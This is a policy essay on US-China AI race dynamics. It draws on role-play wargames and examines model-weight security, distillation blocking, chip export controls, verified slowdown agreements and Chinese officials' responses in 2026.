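No country has run an AI race under a matching policy, but people have acted out AI races in role-playing games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each two-year turn, every team picks up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing the others' choices. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides the results, partly by rolling dice, and a team that builds the most advanced AI must roll to find out whether that AI is safe.

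The games can show how a plan might fail, but not how likely that is. The designers made them mainly for teaching and sped up AI progress in them. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and interpreted them, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Players came mostly from Europe and North America, so their idea of how China's leaders would behave is a guess. At least 39 sessions did include people who had expert knowledge of AI or its governance, or who were training for such work.

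Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Teams that had neglected security were often surprised near the end to find that a rival had their work. Late in the game, one bloc often led in research while the other led in hacking, so a single theft could immediately change the race. A leader that matches its rival's pace runs the same risk if its security is weak, because its ceiling depends on a lead that may already be gone.

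In quite a few sessions, the runner-up attacked the front-runner to stop it from finishing. These players tended to feel justified because they expected the winner's AI to threaten their country's survival. Agreements didn't reliably prevent this. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one team usually cheated. American company teams hid work from their own government much more often than Chinese ones did, which suggests that companies might evade domestic ceilings just as countries might cheat on treaties.

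No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew about the risks and had argued for safety earlier in the session. Having a game to win may have made them bolder, but real companies and governments have a lot to win too. Sessions went better when players paused before reaching that level of AI, or when governments coordinated early.

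Openness had mixed effects. When all research was public, the company teams almost always raced. This counts somewhat against the public research in *AI 2040*, although a treaty also holds companies back there. Openness seemed to help with weapons. Military build-ups, which everyone could see, were often less destabilising than hacking abilities that teams had developed in secret.

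## What would give the leader room to go slower

Even the slowest pace that keeps the leader ahead may be too fast for safety work to keep up. The leader can lower that pace by slowing the rival's own research or by persuading the rival to slow down too. It can also reduce leaks, which makes its lead last longer.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | When it takes effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
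| Better security | Leaks, and the risk of a sudden theft | Weeks for software repairs, years for isolated data centres | Slower research |
| Blocking distillation | Leaks | Weeks to months | Trouble for honest customers, and possible Chinese retaliation |
| Holding back models | Leaks | At once | Revenue and public scrutiny |
| Chip controls | The rival's independent rate | Months to years | Smuggling, and a push for China to make its own chips |
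| A verified agreement | The rival's willingness to stop | Probably years | Inspections, and less secrecy |

In the usual example, the leader is six steps ahead, the rival's independent rate is half a step a month, and leaks close a twelfth of the gap each month. Under the square-root rule for computing power, a rival that loses half its chips keeps about 71% of its independent rate.

| Change | Slowest pace that keeps the leader ahead | Pace that keeps a three-step lead | How long a pause can last |
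|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 8 months |
| Half the leaks | 0.5 | 0.63 | 10 months |
| Half the rival's chips | 0.35 | 0.60 | 11 months |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.48 | 13 months |
| The rival stops too | 0 | 0 | No limit |

Preventing leaks helps a leader that wants to stay ahead by a comfortable margin or plans a pause of fixed length, but it doesn't help one that only wants to stay ahead.

### Security

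RAND grades an AI developer's security by the strongest attacker it could probably keep away from its weights.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person with basic skills, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
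| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same hackers on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

If AI Futures Project is right that American companies are far from secure against state spies, they are at RAND level 3 or below. Anthropic's latest disclosures are consistent with this. The company delayed pre-training its next model mainly to strengthen the security around its weights and improve the model's alignment. No incident or specific concern prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that the work includes fixing more than 18,000 internal security issues. Many of these may be trivial, so the number can't be converted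 into a RAND level, but a company close to level 5 would be unlikely to have so many.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pause set Anthropic back. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another thought that if such a publicly announced pause were fake, a whistleblower would expose it.

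A delay like this could eventually increase the lead if it worked. If the whole American industry stopped for six weeks and used the time to halve the leaks, the lead in the example would shrink from six steps to 4.7. Once the companies went back to full speed, it would return to six in about five months and keep growing towards twelve. Better protection for weights alone would mainly prevent a theft that erases the lead overnight. It would not achieve the same growth, since leaks through distillation and departing staff would continue.

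Methods are harder to protect than weights. AI Futures Project argued that everyone in the industry constantly takes everyone else's ideas, in a defense of its *AI 2027* scenario against readers who thought it underrated China. Much of this happens without spies, because engineers can learn a good deal about a model by talking to it or reading its documentation, and companies hire their competitors' best researchers and question them. The group thinks a determined country could crack down, but only by slowing its own research. For example, many researchers would quit if the government moved them to a military base and took away their phones.

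Protecting a model's weights from theft also does not secure the computers the model runs on. A foreign agency that cannot copy the model might still break into the developer's cluster and use the model there, for example to design weapons. So a developer whose AI does much of its research would need strong protection for its weights, methods and internal use at the same time.

Security specialists disagree about whether level 5 would stop a determined state. Its supporters aim only for an attempted theft of the weights to fail 80 to 90% of the time over two years, if it was among China's three most important hacking operations of the year. Sceptics reply that nobody can protect a file in daily use for that long against such an effort. They also expect companies to refuse the strictest requirements, such as complete isolation from outside networks and vetting of every supplier, and to adopt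 weaker measures while claiming they are just as good. They therefore think it makes more sense to prepare for a theft than to rely on preventing one.

The sceptics are probably right about companies that are racing, because security that strict would make them lose the race. But if companies had already agreed to move at half speed, isolation that slows research by a third wouldn't slow them any further. Good domestic coordination therefore makes strong security more practical, although it doesn't settle whether level 5 would work.

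### Access to models

Blocking distillation works faster than rebuilding data centres, and the companies can begin without the government. They can check who their customers are, close suspicious accounts and hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. Honest customers then have to prove who they are, and they see less of how the model reached an answer. Anthropic reports large reductions in what distillers can extract. The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot are weak evidence that the wider crackdown has had some effect.

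Congress could also pass a law that clearly forbids distillation, since it is unclear whether any existing federal law does. A ban would be hard to enforce in China, but it would give prosecutors a case against American resellers of accounts and transcripts. Washington could also sanction the developers, as Beijing evidently fears, given its promise of countermeasures. In September, Amodei asked for a crackdown on distillation and tighter chip controls. According to Qi, Chinese experts took both requests as evidence that the slowdown was aimed at China.

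Reducing leaks may also make a slowdown easier to agree on within America, even where it barely changes the slowest pace that keeps the country ahead. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspected that American companies had become more willing to slow down because distillation was now harder and Chinese developers were starting to fall behind.

A company can also withhold its best models from release. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. Withholding these models immediately stops others from distilling them and keeps Chinese researchers from using them as assistants.

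The size of the lead limits how long a company can hold a model back. If American developers are six months ahead and release every model six months late, customers will find Chinese models just as good and usually cheaper. With a lead of four to seven months, a delay of two or three months would still leave American products ahead, but a six-month delay might not. Investors will notice the lost sales. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, the largest on record, and shareholders who paid for growth may not accept a long delay. OpenAI has also slowed its internal development, which Altman, quoted by Faisal, said came "at a real competitive cost".

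Holding models back also prevents outsiders from studying the most capable systems. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it would be better for the world if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last, but that they are doing the opposite. *AI 2040* recommends limiting the gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell. Embedded evaluators could replace some of the lost scrutiny, but a few dozen people would not find everything that millions of users find.

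### Chips

Chip controls are the only one of these measures meant to slow the rival's independent progress. AI Futures Project argues that they can keep America ahead. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15% and everyone else 10%. In 2025, Chinese companies were spending around a quarter as much on chips as American ones, and the controls made computing power about 60% more expensive for them. These figures imply that Chinese companies were adding about a sixth as much computing power as American ones (4 × 1.6 = 6.4), so the gap would not close soon.

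The group doesn't think China can make up the difference with talent. Even if China had two to four times as many good researchers, they would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. In the group's model of an intelligence explosion, a research workforce a thousand times larger speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the number of chips stays the same. OpenAI spends six times as much on computing power as on staff, which suggests that it also sees computing power as its bottleneck.

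America had five times as many chips as China, but *AI 2027* gave it a lead of only three to six months through 2028 because American chips are spread over many companies. Google had the most, with about 15% of the world's total, and did not use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China pools two thirds of its chips in one national project, which then has 10% of the world's total, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%.

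If China pooled its chips into one project with half to two thirds as many as the leading American company, the project would do research at 71 to 82% of that company's speed under the square-root rule. The best guess for China's independent rate today is half the company's speed. Pooling would therefore let Beijing raise the pace America has to match without obtaining more chips. America could pool its own chips in response, and Marsh mentions a law that would let the government do this, but he regards such steps as risky and escalatory.

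Controls act slowly because they limit new chips but leave existing ones running. Suppose China's chip stock would otherwise double every six months, as America's does, and perfect controls stopped its growth. After six months China would have half the chips it would have had without controls, and after a year a quarter. If its independent rate started at 0.5 of America's full speed, it would fall to 0.35 after six months and 0.25 after a year.

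Real export controls are far from perfect. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of computing power at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, but it also lists the controls' failures. Specification errors in the 2022 rules let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips, which made DeepSeek's rise possible. News of the December 2024 restrictions leaked that July, giving Chinese companies time to stockpile years' worth of fast memory. In the biggest failure, which the commentary dates to September 2024, TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. The dies gave China roughly as much computing power as a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, while estimates of smuggling at the time ran to tens of thousands of chips.

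The commentary still considers the controls valuable, and compares AI chips to production lines in a factory. A company with few lines can make one excellent product, but it can't make many products, serve many customers or test many new designs. Controls therefore do little to stop China from training one very good model. They have more effect on experiments and on the number of AIs China can run, so they should slow its independent rate more as AIs take over research. The commentary also predicted that China would match American models during 2025, which did not happen.

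Better enforcement of export controls would be cheap. AI Futures Project cites a CNAS recommendation to spend $57 million. Of this, $12 million would pay for a registry of AI chips with random inspections, and the rest would modernise the agency in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose whole budget is about $200 million. The group thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement is mediocre. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment might delay this until the late 2030s.

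The main objection to chip controls is that they give China a reason to build the industry they are meant to hold back. Marsh thinks they are useful if powerful AI arrives soon, but that they encourage smuggling and Chinese chipmaking, which weakens later controls. He thinks controls on chipmaking equipment are better because they delay Chinese production directly, although they may also push China to develop its own equipment. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether chip controls do more good than harm.

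The objection is weaker over the next two years than over the next ten. According to figures Anthropic cites, Huawei's output is a few percent of Nvidia's, and that ratio is falling. Huawei's rival to Nvidia's best server needed about twice the chip and memory area for the same performance, and it used Taiwanese chips and South Korean memory. Chip controls can therefore give some help to a country that wants to slow down in 2027. But if AI doesn't become dangerous until the 2030s, the same controls may by then have helped create a rival that no longer needs foreign chips.

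### A verified slowdown

An agreement would remove the reason for matching China's pace. If China stopped, and the United States could check that it had, both could pause for as long as the safety work required. *AI 2040* describes the most detailed version, in which each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could verify what the others were doing. It would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

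Marsh writes that a deal could fail if either side suspects the other of hiding chips or of using its declared chips to train forbidden models. A registry of where all the AI chips are and who owns them would address the suspicion about hidden chips. The United States could start one alone. It already has powers to get information from American companies, and its intelligence agencies could look for chips abroad, since large data centres run hot and are hard to hide.

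To deal with the misuse of declared chips, Marsh proposes equipment that restricts a data centre to running approved models, so that nobody can train new ones there. The data centre could keep serving customers, which matters because AI companies would lobby hard against any plan that unplugged their chips. The equipment isn't finished yet. A government would have to pay for its development, test it on small data centres and train a few thousand installers and auditors.

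According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project running on smuggled chips would then be too small to keep up.

A long pause creates its own danger because chips accumulate while it lasts. If computing power doubled every six months through a three-year pause, there would be 64 times as much at the end. Under the square-root rule, a race that restarted then would run eight times as fast. In *AI 2040*, each side can therefore destroy the chips the other has added since the deal. Each might hold a remote kill switch for the other's new chips, or each might put its new data centres on neutral ground near the other, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones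 in Canada.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical forum essay, objects that the plan covers how the two countries would punish each other but not how they would settle a disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American ones want it banned, and the two presidents shout and bargain until Xi gives way. The writer doubts that either government would put its economy at the other's mercy on those terms. Evidence of dangerous AI would come from a panel of quarrelling experts, which is much less clear than radar showing nuclear missiles in the air. If China's economy relied less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might also one day gain by triggering the mutual destruction on purpose.

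AI Futures Project replied that it would welcome a better procedure, and that open research plus the threat of losing chips would still be an improvement on today, when the two countries have neither. That is fair, but governments judge an agreement partly by the disputes they expect under it, so the missing procedure is an obstacle to signing as well as a problem for later.

### China's answer so far

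China has publicly rejected American calls for a slowdown. Ma Jihua, a telecom expert quoted by Qi in September, predicted that no company would actually slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only hamper efforts to govern AI. Zhou Mi, another expert quoted by Qi, nevertheless called for coordination between the major economies.

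The refusal became more detailed on December 2, at a forum in Hong Kong. Faisal, citing the South China Morning Post, quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee for AI strategy, as saying "Development is paramount." Gao opposed using "one concern or another" to justify restrictions that hinder AI development. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace instead of a handful of company chiefs.

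Both men did favor some restrictions, however. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which is close to Amodei's worry about AI that builds better AI. Gong suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements alongside innovation. Aviation regulators ground aircraft that fail their tests but do not limit how fast manufacturers invent. China might therefore accept a shared requirement that AI systems pass safety tests long before it accepted a shared limit on the pace of development. The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, pointed to the weakness of any such requirement, warning that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set.

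The US and Chinese governments have begun official talks on AI, but they have not discussed the pace of development. They held their first dialogue on AI during their September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which commit them only to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi was more cautious.

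The next round of talks was due in November, but by the middle of that month the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-U.S. AI dialogue: what should be discussed next", 2026), Abiri, the critic of "Regulation Sacrifice", proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That topic would fit Gong's comparison with aviation.

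### Whether a stronger America would get a deal

Security, distillation blocks and chip controls all strengthen America's position if there is no deal. Marsh sees arguments on both sides about whether this makes a deal more likely. If one side's gain in the race is the other's loss, a stronger America worsens China's prospects and gives it more reason to negotiate. But a stronger America also has less reason to negotiate, and China may feel more threatened and race harder.

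Both can be true. As an invented example, suppose a verified slowdown is worth 6 points to each country, and each signs only if it expects fewer than 6 points from racing.

| Situation | Value of racing to America | Value of racing to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is confident | 4 | 6.5 | China refuses |
| America is somewhat stronger | 5 | 5.5 | Both would sign |
| America is much stronger | 6.5 | 4 | America refuses |
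| As in the second row, but racing is safer for both | 6.5 | 7 | Both refuse |

Extra American strength helps in the first situation, but too much of it does harm in the second. The last row reflects Marsh's worry that making a race less dangerous leaves both sides with less to gain from avoiding one.

The public statements of 2026 look most like the first row. Chinese advisers see no need to slow down, and the *AI 2040* critique argues that they have grounds for confidence, since China already leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and electricity. The critique puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and argues that Beijing probably would not regard such a gap as fatal, even if it was. AI Futures Project accepted that this would weaken China's motive for a deal, but noted that America would want the deal more if China caught up.

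A somewhat stronger American position would therefore probably help at present, provided Washington used it to bargain. How America gets stronger also matters, because better security at home takes nothing from China that it had a right to, while chip controls visibly hold it back. Chinese experts already cite the controls as proof that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping the controls, so his plan has to overcome that suspicion. Marsh's preferred compromise is to sell China chips with built-in verification, which would turn the controls into something America could trade.

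### Secrecy and inspection

The secrecy a leader needs to match its rival's pace conflicts with the openness it needs to reach a deal. Marsh notes that level 5 data centres would greatly reduce the risk of theft but could make a secret intelligence explosion more likely, because "bad security is kind of like transparency". While Chinese spies can see into American laboratories, Beijing has some idea of what America is building, but without that view it might assume the worst. Marsh adds that a company has less incentive to push ahead if it expects a rival to steal the result, so strong security could also make racing more attractive.

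*AI 2040* resolves the conflict in favour of openness. It would make research public, which in the model means that methods leak completely and at once, though customers' conversations would stay private. This does America little harm during a joint pause, because China is not allowed to use the methods to go further. But if the deal collapsed, America would restart level with China, with only its faster research to pull it ahead.

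Inspectors could verify a joint limit on computing power without learning how a company trains its models. They would need only a count of its chips and a device that shows only whether a data centre is training models or serving customers. A limit on capability would require tests of unreleased models, and a shared safety gate might require inspectors to examine how a company trained them, which would expose valuable secrets.

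Marsh recommends starting with chips. His first agreement would cover only mutual transparency about AI progress and verification at each side's large data centres, without limiting what either country may build. China would then have a reliable way to follow American activity without spying, so American companies could tighten their security with less risk of alarming Beijing. He would begin planning the agreement immediately, because with every year of delay there will be more chips to find, and more of them will be Chinese.
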